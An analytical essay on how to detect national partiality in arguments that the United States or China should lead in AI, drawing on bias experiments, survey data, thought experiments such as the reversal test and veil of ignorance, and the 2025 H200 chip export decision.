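One way to test for national bias is to describe the same act twice, changing only the country that did it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, then asked 320 first-year students about 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. They used factor analysis to find which answers tended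 to go together. For both countries, the students' attitudes to warlike or hostile acts did so, but the three smaller groups of actions found for one country had little in common with those for the other. The students seem to have understood some actions differently depending on which country did them. They might, for instance, have seen foreign aid as generosity from one country and as buying influence from the other.

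*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* later repeated Oskamp's test with American and French-Canadian students, using his statements that still applied and adding newer ones. Both groups had a double standard. The Canadians were not judging their own country, so loyalty to one's nation can't be the whole explanation. They may have felt loyal to the Western side in the Cold War, or they may have believed the Soviet Union was more dangerous.

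That second possibility makes all experiments of this kind hard to interpret. An American student in 1962 who minded Soviet missiles in Cuba more than American missiles in Turkey may have been favouring her own country, or she may have thought the Soviet Union was more likely to use its missiles, in which case the two acts were not the same to her.

Peace proposals allow a tighter comparison because researchers can keep the wording the same and change only the supposed author. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues found that Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli-written peace plan when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Psychologists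 call this *reactive devaluation*. If this also happens with AI, Americans would like a proposed limit on training large models less if it came from Beijing than if the same proposal came from Washington.

The supposed author is still a clue to what a plan means. Negotiators seldom propose things that hurt their own side, so it is reasonable to ask who wrote the terms when they are vague. Maoz and colleagues devoted a third study to how different readings of the terms contributed to the effect. They also found that people did not always divide by nationality. Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. Arab participants thought the same about their own side, but Jewish "doves" did not. An American who distrusts the president might likewise dislike an AI agreement because the president negotiated it.

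### What each side thinks the other wants

Arguments about AI leadership often depend on the claim that one country wants a lead for protection and the other wants it for domination. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on both sides of real conflicts to explain each side's behaviour. "Love" here means a side's love for its own people, and "hate" means its hatred of its opponents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate the motives of either their own party or the other one. In the next two studies, representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians rated the motives behind both sides' support for violence.

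| Average rating given by | Own side: love | Own side: hatred | Other side: love | Other side: hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

(The questions about parties differed from those about Israelis and Palestinians, so it is best to compare numbers within a row.)

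All three groups thought love explained their own side's behaviour better than hatred did, and that the reverse was true of their opponents, though the difference was tiny when Palestinians judged their own side. Israelis said their own side acted more from love than from hatred, while Palestinians said the opposite about Israelis. At least one group must be wrong, but the ratings can't show which. Waytz and colleagues say they use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a mistake.

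In a fourth study, of 498 other Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred rather than love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These correlations are weak, and the causation may partly run the other way, since someone who has given up on talks may conclude that the opponent acts out of hatred. Similarly, an American who thinks that China wants to lead in AI out of hostility to Americans may see little point in proposing shared limits.

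The fifth study is the most useful for separating wishes from beliefs. It offered some of its 331 Democrats and Republicans money for rating the other party's motives accurately. Participants not offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those offered money rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. They were also a little more optimistic about resolving the conflict.

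The offer of money gave participants no new information about the other party, so their unpaid answers can't simply have been their considered beliefs. But wishful thinking may not explain the whole difference between the paid and unpaid answers. Payment may also have made people more careful, or less inclined to use the questionnaire to insult their opponents. Some may have guessed that the obvious answer was probably wrong because a researcher was paying for accuracy.

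Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same asymmetry in two more samples of American party supporters, 635 people in 2018 and 641 in 2019. It was about as large as in the original study of the parties, and it persisted when 500 of the second group answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but they did not think any better of their own party's. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan in advance). They also measured the feeling of threat without trying to change it, so they can't say that it caused people to think worse of the other party's motives.

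If something similar is true of countries, a person can misjudge a rival without overrating her own country. A senator who is frank about American failings may still be too ready to believe the worst about China because she fears it.

### Overrating one's country's part in history

Some surveys ask people for a number, which makes exaggeration easier to see. *We Made History* (2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries how much the country they lived in had contributed to world history, from 0 to 100 percent. The average answer was 11 percent in Switzerland, 30 percent in the United States and 61 percent in Russia. The 35 averages added up to 1,156 percent. Scientific American's *Which Countries Are the Stars of World History?* gives the Chinese average as 42 percent and notes that the students did not represent their countries' populations.

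Loyalty may explain part of this. Students who were prouder of their country and more loyal to it tended to give higher estimates, and the link was noticeable in Russia, Italy and Australia. But according to Scientific American, there was no such link in China or Austria, where less patriotic students apparently overestimated as much as the others.

For *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,338 people from 11 countries. They asked those from eight former Allied countries what share of the victory was due to their own country. Americans said 54 percent on average and Chinese participants 37 percent, and the eight countries' averages added up to 309 percent. The same people then had to divide 100 percent among the eight countries and a category for all others. Americans' average for their own country fell to 37 percent, and Chinese participants'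 fell to 17 percent. People from the other ten countries gave the United States 27 percent.

Just having to think about the other countries reduced the American claim by about a third and the Chinese claim by more than half, even though respondents learned nothing about the war between the two questions.

Russians claimed the most credit, 75 percent at first and 64 percent when they had to divide it. But they may have the best case. The Soviet Union suffered an enormous share of the deaths, and Roediger and colleagues quote the British historian Richard Overy, who wrote in 1997 that few would now deny that the Soviet war effort was the most important factor in defeating Germany. A high opinion of one's own country may be partly or even largely right, so it is not a measure of bias.

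People also exaggerate a place's importance when they have no loyalty to it. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes experiments by Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues about a made-up country called Oloram. In one experiment, Oloram had five territories. Participants who estimated the historical contribution of only one territory gave it 39 percent on average, while those who rated all five gave each about 20 percent, the sensible estimate without other information. In another experiment, Oloram had 20 territories, so the sensible estimate was 5 percent. Participants who knew almost nothing about the territory they were rating said 14 percent, and those who had read detailed information about it said 36 percent.

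People seem to overrate whatever they are thinking about and know most about, even when it is a territory of the fictional Oloram, which nobody feels patriotic about. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a study of American states that found the same with real places. The more people could recall about their home state compared with two others, the more they overstated its influence.

An American who has read a hundred articles about American AI companies and five about Chinese ones may therefore overrate the American companies even if she feels no patriotism. This kind of error is relatively easy to reduce. She can read more about the Chinese companies, and before deciding how much the world needs an American lead, she can write down what other countries might contribute and what else might happen.

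### Wishes or prior beliefs?

In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that prior beliefs could explain all its results. As Kunda recounts, they thought people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they wanted them to be true.

An example with invented numbers shows why this objection is serious. Suppose an American reads a news report that a country's intelligence agency has used AI to spy on journalists abroad. At first, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the news outlet is reliable. A reliable outlet would publish the accusation if and only if it were true, while an unreliable one would publish it half the time, whether or not it were true. Based on her past reading, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China does this kind of spying and a 20 percent chance that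 the United States does.

If the report is about China, the probability that the outlet is reliable becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

If the same report is about the United States, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

She ends up trusting the outlet less than half as much when it accuses her own country, although the calculation doesn't include what she wants to be true. A Chinese reader with the opposite prior beliefs would trust it less when it accuses China. A researcher who saw only their ratings of the outlet might conclude that both were reasoning from loyalty.

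This defends her reasoning, but not the beliefs she started with. Her 80 and 20 percent may come from newspapers that report more on Chinese spying than on American spying, or from what she chose to read, partly out of loyalty, over the past twenty years.

One of Kunda's two replies to the critics rests on experiments in which people freely agreed to argue against their own opinion. They tended to move towards the view they had argued for, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. But when researchers gave them a tranquilliser, their opinions didn't change. A tranquilliser probably wouldn't matter if only prior beliefs were involved, so this is good evidence that feelings sometimes affect what people believe.

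She also replied that the critics had to keep assuming that groups had different prior beliefs without any plausible reason for the difference. This argument is weaker for Americans and Chinese people, who grow up with different schoolbooks and news. Their prior beliefs about the two countries would probably differ even if none of them cared who won.

Kunda says that to detect the effect of a wish, researchers have to compare how people with opposite wishes respond to the same message, or how people with the same wish respond to messages with opposite conclusions. Neither comparison is enough by itself to show national bias, because people's beliefs about the countries being compared usually differ along with their wishes.

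A better experiment would vary which country participants want to succeed without changing their prior beliefs. Researchers could describe the AI programmes of two unfamiliar countries, toss a coin to decide which one each participant would support, and offer a prize to participants whose country did better in a later assessment. Everyone would then judge the same mixed evidence. Because of the coin toss, the two groups would have the same prior beliefs on average, so if each group judged its own country more favourably, the wish for it to succeed would be the likely cause. However, participants would support their country for only ten minutes, so the experiment could show that such wishes affect judgment, but not how much they affect real patriots with a lifelong attachment to their country.

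Researchers could also work with real Americans and Chinese people and try to make half of each group care more about accuracy, as Waytz and colleagues did with money. The timing would matter, because in experiments that Kunda describes, people judged more carefully if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their opinions to others, but not if they were told afterwards. Wanting to be accurate doesn't always help, since people also need to know a better way of reasoning. Someone who wants to judge a speech about AI fairly should probably decide how to judge it before hearing it.

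### From the experiments to a speech about AI

A listener has good reason to expect some bias from both American and Chinese speakers. The evidence about Americans is stronger, because they took part in more of these studies. The Chinese results come from the two surveys about history, one of which included only people who could answer in English. But fear of a rival and knowing more about one's own country are common everywhere, and it would be surprising if they didn't affect Chinese people too.

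These findings don't show how much to discount a particular argument. Americans' estimates of their country's share in the victory fell by 17 points from one question to the next, so even one survey gave no single figure for how much they overrated it. Subtracting such a figure from a senator's claim about AI would be even less justified. She may have checked her case more carefully than most people, or, like the Russians in Roediger's survey, she may be making a large claim with good evidence behind it.

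A listener can use these findings to decide what to check first. A claim about how many journalists a government has jailed is relatively easy to verify. Claims about what Washington or Beijing wants from an AI lead need more care, because rivals give such different accounts of each other's motives, and records of past conduct rarely settle which account is right. A listener can also apply Oskamp's method to a speech by changing the country and keeping the act the same.

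## Step four: change the country and keep the facts

People often answer a speech about American leadership in AI by asking how the speaker would like it if a Chinese official gave the same speech. Disliking the Chinese speech isn't enough to show national partiality. The invented senator can admit she would dislike it and explain that the United States holds free elections while China imprisons Uyghurs by the hundred thousand. She would then be judging the countries by their conduct, just as someone who gives the car keys to a sober friend and not a drunk one is judging by who can drive safely.

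Swapping the names changes both whose country would lead and what that country is like. If the senator's answer changes, a listener can't tell which of the two was the reason. Experiments on double standards have the same problem. A better test changes whose country it is but keeps its institutions and conduct the same.

### Four cases instead of two

The listener asks the senator to rate four possible leaders from 0 to 10 by how good their lead would be for the world, counting everyone equally. Two of them are the real countries, a democratic United States and an autocratic China. The other two are imaginary: an American autocracy that censors and spies as China does now, and a democratic China with free elections and independent courts. The kind of lead and its size stay the same throughout. Suppose she gives these invented ratings:

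| Invented ratings | Democratic | Autocratic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own country leads | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The rival leads | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | |

She rates a lead by her own country 4 points higher than a lead by the rival if both are democracies, and 5 points higher if both are autocracies, so on average she adds 4.5 points for the country being hers. She rates a lead by a democracy 3 points higher than a lead by an autocracy if the country is her own, and 4 points higher if it is the rival, an average of 3.5 points for democracy.

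The simple swap would have compared only the two real countries, which she rates 9 and 1. She could then have attributed the whole gap of 8, which is the sum of the two averages, to democracy, and no one could have shown otherwise. Her four ratings show that democracy doesn't account for all of it. She even rates an autocratic America (6) above a democratic China (5), which is hard to reconcile with her claim that the world needs a democracy in the lead.

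A Chinese official with exactly the same two preferences, for his own country and for democracy, would give an autocratic China 6 and a democratic America 5, so he would want China to lead. He and the senator reach opposite conclusions even though they agree about how much democracy matters.

A real Chinese official would more likely say that something else matters, such as a country's record of reducing poverty or staying out of wars. The listener can then build the four cases around that record and ask the official how he would rate an American lead if the two countries' records were swapped.

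The senator passes if her ratings hardly depend on whose country it is, for example if she gives both democracies 8 and both autocracies 2. This shows that she applies one standard to both countries, though she may still overestimate what a democracy's lead would do for Kenyans. If she fails, something other than the facts described in the cases is affecting her ratings. Her claim may still be true. Without the 4.5 points for her own country, she still has 3.5 points in favour of the democracy. That is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason than 8 points suggested.

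If the listener asks which lead she *wants*, extra points for her own country may only reflect partiality, which is permissible within limits. The extra points become a problem when she says they measure what is good for the world.

She may also fill in details that the imaginary cases leave out. She may suppose that an autocratic America would still have some stubborn judges, or that a new Chinese democracy would soon collapse. These are beliefs about the facts, so the listener should settle them in the description ("China has been a stable democracy for forty years") and ask her to rate the cases again. If the extra points for her own country mostly disappear, they probably came from the details she had filled in. If they don't, loyalty becomes a more likely explanation. She might add that she can at least vote against a bad American government, but voters in a democratic China could do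 the same to theirs.

Anyone who sees all four cases together can guess the point of the exercise and make her answers more alike, so with a large audience it is better to give each person one case and compare the averages. The size of each effect also depends on the descriptions. A milder autocracy would have made the regime seem less important to the senator, so 4.5 is not a measurement of her patriotism.

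### Would a Japanese lead do?

A democratic China is hard to picture, so it is easier to test the argument with existing democracies. An American who says that a democracy must lead in AI can consider whether she would be content if Japan, India or the European Union had a lead as large and secure as the one she wants for the United States.

The question is more relevant to some speakers than to others. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which doesn't mention democracy. She also reports Dario Amodei's view that the United States and other democratic countries need to stay ahead of China. Someone who takes Amodei's wording literally should be nearly as pleased by a breakthrough in Tokyo as by one in San Francisco.

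If the advocate would accept a Japanese lead, that is some evidence that she cares about the kind of country that leads. If she wouldn't, she may want an American lead because it is American, or she may have a good reason to distinguish the two countries. Japan might be less able than the United States to protect its laboratories from attack or to resist Chinese pressure. The listener can add those abilities to the imagined case and see if she still objects. India is a less clear test, because V-Dem has in recent years classed it as an electoral autocracy, meaning its elections fall short of democratic standards. Someone who accepts Japan but not India might be applying her principle carefully.

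An American also gives up fairly little by accepting a Japanese lead. Japan is an ally that hosts American troops and relies on American protection, so she may expect Washington to keep a good deal of influence over how Japan uses its lead. A democracy that often disagrees with Washington is a harder case. Brazil is one example, and V-Dem rates it above the United States. But nobody expects Brazil to lead, so she can agree to a Brazilian lead without giving anything up.

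The same question applies to a speaker from China. If he says China should lead because it would share its technology with poorer countries, he can consider whether it would be just as good for Brazil or Indonesia to lead if they shared as much.

Polls mostly ask Americans about the United States alone, so they don't show how people would answer if the country were changed. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Someone could call an American lead important out of love for America or because she thinks the leader should be a democracy. A pollster could begin to separate these motives by asking half the sample about an American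 lead and the other half about a Japanese one.

People outside the United States seem to trust Japan. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), a survey of Australians, 89 percent trusted Japan at least somewhat to act responsibly in the world. Only 31 percent said the same of the United States, Australia's main ally, and 28 percent of China. An American who wants AI to be led by a democracy that other countries will accept has some reason to take the case for Japan seriously.

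### More of a lead, or less?

The tests so far change who leads. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's test, from *The Reversal Test* (2006), changes how much of something there is. They were writing about ways to enhance human intelligence and wanted to detect *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way. According to the definition quoted in EA Forum's *The reversal test*, someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, has to explain why. For both to be bad, the present amount would have to be at or near the best one, which would be quite a coincidence.

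Suppose a speaker says it would be dangerous for America's share of the world's computing power to fall from 74 percent, the figure Kumari gives, to 60. Would it be good for the share to rise to 90? If he says that would be dangerous too, he has to explain what is special about 74. Perhaps America needs enough computing power to deter an attack but would frighten its rivals if it had much more, or perhaps any sudden change would be risky. If he has no explanation, he has probably assumed that the current balance of power is the natural one.

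Someone who wants the biggest possible American lead may be as partial as anyone, but he passes the reversal test easily because he thinks more is better. The test is therefore useful only when a speaker defends the present gap. Bostrom and Ord accept, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, that people can often meet the challenge. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that their description of the test needs modifying and disputes their account of the burden of proof.

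### Choosing without knowing your country

Another approach is to leave the countries as they are and put the speaker behind the veil of ignorance, so that she chooses between policies as if she might turn out to be anyone in the world. She would have about a 4 percent chance of being American, a 17 percent chance of being Chinese and a 79 percent chance of being from somewhere else, such as Kenya, Brazil, India or Denmark.

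There are two well-known accounts of how she should then choose, and they can give different answers.

The economist John Harsanyi thought a person behind the veil of ignorance should assume she has an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives her the highest expected well-being. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that people who reason this way would agree to maximise average well-being. On the invented figures used earlier, the expected gain from a US lead is the world total of 32.02 divided by the population in billions, 8.20, or about 3.90. Because the population is the same in every outcome, the outcome with the highest total also has the highest average.

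This is the same as counting a compatriot exactly as much as a foreigner. For a US lead to beat shared development, an American had to count about 8.9 times as much as anyone else. Behind the veil the senator has no compatriots that she knows of, so everyone counts once and she chooses shared development. In general, an argument for a national lead passes Harsanyi's version only if its break-even weight is less than one. (At exactly one she would be indifferent.)

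John Rawls rejected the assumption that one is equally likely to turn out to be anybody. *Utilitarianism and the original position*, a Pomona College handout, quotes his objection that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for it. He used a cautious rule called *maximin*, which means comparing the worst position under each option and choosing the option where that position is best, without considering probabilities.

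| Invented outcome | Expected gain with equal chances | Smallest gain of any group |
|---|---|---|
| US lead | 3.90 | 2 (Chinese people) |
| Shared development | 5.21 | 5 (third countries) |
| Chinese lead | 3.86 | 3 (Americans and third countries) |

Both rules rank shared development first. In this table, Harsanyi's rule puts the US lead narrowly ahead of the Chinese one, but maximin appears to put the US lead last because it does so little for Chinese people.

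However, that misuses maximin, because Rawls was concerned with how much people end up with, not how much they gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Americans start at 60, Chinese people at 25 and people in third countries at 20. People in third countries are then worst off in every case, with 24 under a US lead, 25 under shared development and 23 under a Chinese lead. The US lead is now better than the Chinese one under both rules.

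The rules still differ in what could change the result. Harsanyi's rule would let a large enough gain to Americans make up for losses elsewhere. No gain to Americans could do so under Rawls's rule while people in third countries were worst off and did better under shared development, so no break-even weight can express his rule.

Rawls also gave special protection to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people behind his veil would choose two principles of justice, the first of which guarantees equal basic rights and liberties. A speaker whose main fear is that a Chinese lead would spread surveillance and censorship may therefore find more support in Rawls than in Harsanyi, whose chooser could accept some censorship in return for enough prosperity. She would still need to show that the lead would have that effect. Rawls designed the veil for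 the institutions of a single society, and when he later wrote about international relations, the people behind it represented whole peoples. He did not accept extending it to everyone in the world.

If a policy passes this test, the speaker can defend it without favouring her own people, as long as her estimates are right. If it fails, it may still be permissible, but she needs the partiality claim, with all its limits, to defend it, and she should stop saying that the policy is best for everyone.

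The veil hides the speaker's nationality but not her beliefs. A senator who is sure that Americans bring freedom wherever they go will still believe this behind the veil, and will conclude that a random Kenyan would be lucky to have an American lead. Averages also mislead, since "people in third countries" include both Danish dentists and Congolese miners, and the worst-off person in the world is much worse off than the average in any of these groups. Maximin can also be too cautious because it ignores probabilities. If every option carries some chance that people lose control of AI, the worst position may be equally terrible in all of them, and maximin would then rank the options equally, however likely that disaster is under each.

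### Asking outsiders

Nobody can really forget their nationality, but pollsters can ask people in third countries what they think. If a country's lead would be good for everyone, one might expect many of them to welcome it.

Pew Research Center has twice asked people abroad whether they trust the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers the earlier survey, conducted in 25 countries with 28,333 adults outside the United States, surveyed between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers the later one, conducted with 13,696 adults in 12 other countries between February and May 2026.

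| Percentage who trust each to regulate AI | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries, 2025 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| Kenya, 2025 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Brazil, 2025 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Median of 12 countries, 2026 | 34 | 35 | 43 |

The two surveys covered different countries, mostly rich ones in 2025 and mostly middle-income ones in 2026. People in middle-income countries tend to think better of China, so the results do not show a sudden rise in trust in China. In 2026, China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, while the United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines.

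Many people trust their own government more than any of these. The median share who did trust their own government was 55 percent in 2025, slightly above the figure for the EU. We would expect this if people everywhere are partial to their own countries or know them better. It is also a reason to doubt that people around the world want another country to lead.

Answers to more general questions are mixed. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) covers 42,151 people in 36 countries, whom Pew also surveyed between February and May 2026. By Michigan Public's (2026) count, people thought better of China than of the United States in 25 of those countries, and better of the United States in only six. Kenyans were positive about both (76 percent for China and 63 percent for the United States), and Brazilians were almost evenly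 split.

Some of the detailed answers are closer to what the senator needs to know. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 57 percent said that China considers the interests of countries like theirs when it makes foreign policy, compared with 42 percent for the United States. A median of 75 percent thought the United States interferes a fair amount or a great deal in other countries' affairs, and 45 percent thought so of China. But across all 36 countries, 39 percent said that the American government respects its own people's freedoms, compared with 26 percent for the Chinese government. Many outsiders seem to distinguish between how a government treats its citizens and how it treats foreigners.

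None of these questions is quite the right one, because someone may trust the EU to write good rules for AI without wanting it to lead, or favour China because it built a local railway. Predictions are even less useful. Latin Times describes a November 2025 poll of nearly 26,000 adults in 21 countries, in which people in much of the world expected China's influence to grow over the next decade, but people can expect this growth while dreading it.

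#### Why outsiders may be wrong

Outsiders may know very little about AI. In 2025 only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, and they were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half of people had heard even a little. Kenyans' nearly equal trust in the United States and China may therefore be weak evidence of how either country handles the technology.

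Many people probably answer from their general feelings about a country. Poushter and colleagues found that 57 percent of Turks who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who didn't. For China the figures were 55 and 21 percent. Those feelings can change quickly. In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a good opinion of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent in three years, while the share with a good opinion of China rose from 32 to 46 percent. The latest fieldwork also overlapped with the start of an American and Israeli war against Iran. Some of the change may be a reasonable response to what the two governments did, but anger at a particular president isn't a good guide to an AI lead that could last for decades.

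Outsiders have loyalties and interests of their own. In 2026, 90 percent of Pakistanis had a good opinion of China, which is a close partner of Pakistan and a rival of India, Pakistan's own rival. In Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, only 11 percent did. These people may be judging what is good for their own country, which helps show whether a lead would benefit people there but doesn't settle what would be best overall. Censorship also affects what people know, since many abuses in China are hard for reporters to document, while people all over the world can read about American scandals in American newspapers.

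A median also counts every country once, so Sweden's 10 million people have as much influence on it as India's 1.4 billion. India has more than a fifth of the people in third countries, and in 2026, 45 percent of Indians had a good opinion of the United States, while 23 percent had a good opinion of China. Counting people instead of countries would therefore help the American case, although the added weight of Pakistan, Indonesia and Bangladesh would count against it.

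A country passes the outsider test if people from many regions, including some who depend on neither power, would welcome its lead after learning what it involves. Passing would be good evidence for the superiority claim, though outsiders can't speak for Americans and Chinese, whose interests also count. Neither country clearly passes on present polling. If a country fails, its lead may still benefit everyone, but its advocates have to explain why so many of the people who are supposed to benefit don't think so. Propaganda is sometimes the right explanation, but a loyal citizen of either country would also blame propaganda if the outsiders were right.

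A better version of the test would recruit panels in places like Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta and let American and Chinese advocates present their evidence. The panel members would then say which outcome they prefer, with "neither country leads" as one of the choices.

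## Step five: check what would change the speaker's mind, and which policies follow

The invented senator can say what she likes about a democratic China or a Japanese lead in AI, because she doesn't expect to see either. She would find it harder to hide how she reacts to real news, or which policies she supports when her country's interests differ from the world's.

### Naming the evidence in advance

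The superiority claim is partly a prediction about what a country would do with a large advantage, so some findings should make a person less confident in it. For the American version, they include:

- further weakening of elections, courts or Congress
- proof that an American agency had used AI to spy on peaceful critics, at home or abroad
- better safety practice in Chinese laboratories than in American ones

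Someone who believes the Chinese version should be less confident if Chinese companies withheld their best models from poorer countries, or if Beijing cut off a government that disagreed with it.

The listener should ask the senator in advance which findings would change her mind. Kunda's review showed that people are good at justifying what they want to believe, and after a bad year for the courts it is easy to decide that the courts never mattered much. Her answer can be rough. If she says that an American V-Dem score below 0.4 would stop her wanting a permanent lead, the listener can remind her of that if the score falls that low.

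She also has to let evidence count in both directions. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that an American lead would be better for the world, and would be 85 percent sure if she learned that Chinese laboratories kept their safety tests secret. Learning that they published the tests must then make her less than 80 percent sure. If she had thought secrecy and publication equally likely, her confidence should fall to 75 percent. If she would call secrecy reckless and publication propaganda, she is no longer treating the laboratories' choice as evidence.

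Anthropic uses the poor publication record of Chinese laboratories to support its case for a democratic lead, but its paper doesn't name any finding that would count against that case or discuss the recent decline in American democracy. Policy papers seldom list what would prove them wrong, so these omissions are only weak evidence of bias. A reader could fairly ask what the company would conclude if most of the leading Chinese laboratories published thorough tests next year. It could still favour an American lead for other reasons, such as repression in Xinjiang, but it should be a little less sure.

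### Revision, steadfastness and new reasons

An honest advocate who gets bad news about her country may revise her view without changing sides. The senator might still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but want a shorter lead or stricter limits on what the president can do with it. A fall in America's V-Dem democracy score weakens the case for a lasting lead more than the case for being ahead this year.

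She may also have good reason to keep her view. If the American score fell from 0.57 to 0.50, she could point out that China's was still 0.04. That reply is reasonable if she would accept the same kind of reply from a Chinese official, and if she admits that the drop is some evidence against her view.

Small concessions add up. Suppose again that she starts at 80 percent, and that each of three unrelated findings is twice as likely if her claim is false as if it is true. Her odds start at 4 to 1 and halve each time, so her confidence should fall to 67 percent, then 50, then 33. She could reasonably keep her view after the first finding. If she is still 80 percent sure after the third, she has explained each one away separately and never added them up. (Two organisations that mark a country down for the same events have not made two unrelated findings, so the second should move her less.)

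A third response is to switch reasons. Suppose the senator says that America should lead because its courts restrain the president. When the courts lose a few important cases, she cites the caution of American laboratories instead. When Chinese laboratories become just as cautious, she talks about jobs. Each reason may be a good one, and people often have several reasons for the same view. But losing one should leave her less sure. If she is exactly as sure as before, her view probably didn't depend much on that reason. By turning to jobs, she has also moved from a superiority claim to a partiality claim. The listener can ask whether she would have wanted an American lead if jobs had been the only reason from the start. If she says yes, they can discuss the jobs argument on its own.

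### Choices on which the two claims disagree

Many policies make sense whether a speaker cares mainly about her own country or about everyone, so a listener can't infer her reasons from her support for them. Better cybersecurity at American laboratories is one example. The listener can learn more from choices where the speaker's country would gain from one option and the world from another. The table lists such choices for an American speaker, and a Chinese speaker can swap the names.

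| Choice | If the reason is partiality | If the reason is that a US lead is best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI chips to friendly autocracies | Sell if it makes Americans richer or safer | Sell only if people everywhere, including the autocrat's subjects, would be better off on balance |
| Accepting an ally's lead | Accept it if Americans can't do better | Welcome it if the ally would use the lead at least as well |
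| Sharing the benefits with foreigners | Share when Americans get enough in return | Share where it does the most good, even for nothing in return |
| Giving outsiders a say | Offer it when it buys support | Offer it to the people affected, unless it would lead to worse decisions |
| Limiting the US government's use of AI | Protect Americans | Protect foreigners as well |
| Giving up the lead for a safer joint arrangement | Agree if Americans would be better off | Agree if the world would be better off, even at some cost to Americans |

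The middle column describes partiality alone. A decent patriot would also respect foreigners' rights, so she might refuse to sell an autocrat a system for hunting dissidents however much he offered.

The last row is usually the hardest for someone who makes the superiority claim. In the invented welfare figures used earlier, Americans gain less from shared development than from a US lead, but the world as a whole gains much more. A senator who accepted those figures and still insisted on a US lead could not say she wanted it for everyone's sake. A real senator could reject the figures, or doubt that China would keep to the arrangement, and the listener would then have to ask what evidence would change her mind.

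### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The Biden administration had restricted such sales because it feared the Chinese military would use the chips. Trump said that the United States would receive 25 percent and that the deal would help taxpayers, create jobs and strengthen American manufacturing, while keeping national security strong (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*).

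Other officials gave similar reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, told a House committee that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that Nvidia's best chips would remain unavailable to China. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) also reports that he told a congressman worried about nuclear weapons design that China already had chips that could do such work.

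These are all reasons to think the sales are good for Americans, or at least not dangerous to them. The critics also argued from the effects on Americans. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Democratic senators warned of deadlier weapons and cyberattacks on American businesses. They also complained that the chips would strengthen China's economy and manufacturing, a complaint that, taken alone, treats a gain to Chinese people as a loss.

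The detailed conditions are more informative than the speeches. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must show that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States
- chips of that model sent to China will have no more than half the total computing power of those sold for use in the United States
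- the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the buyer will keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips

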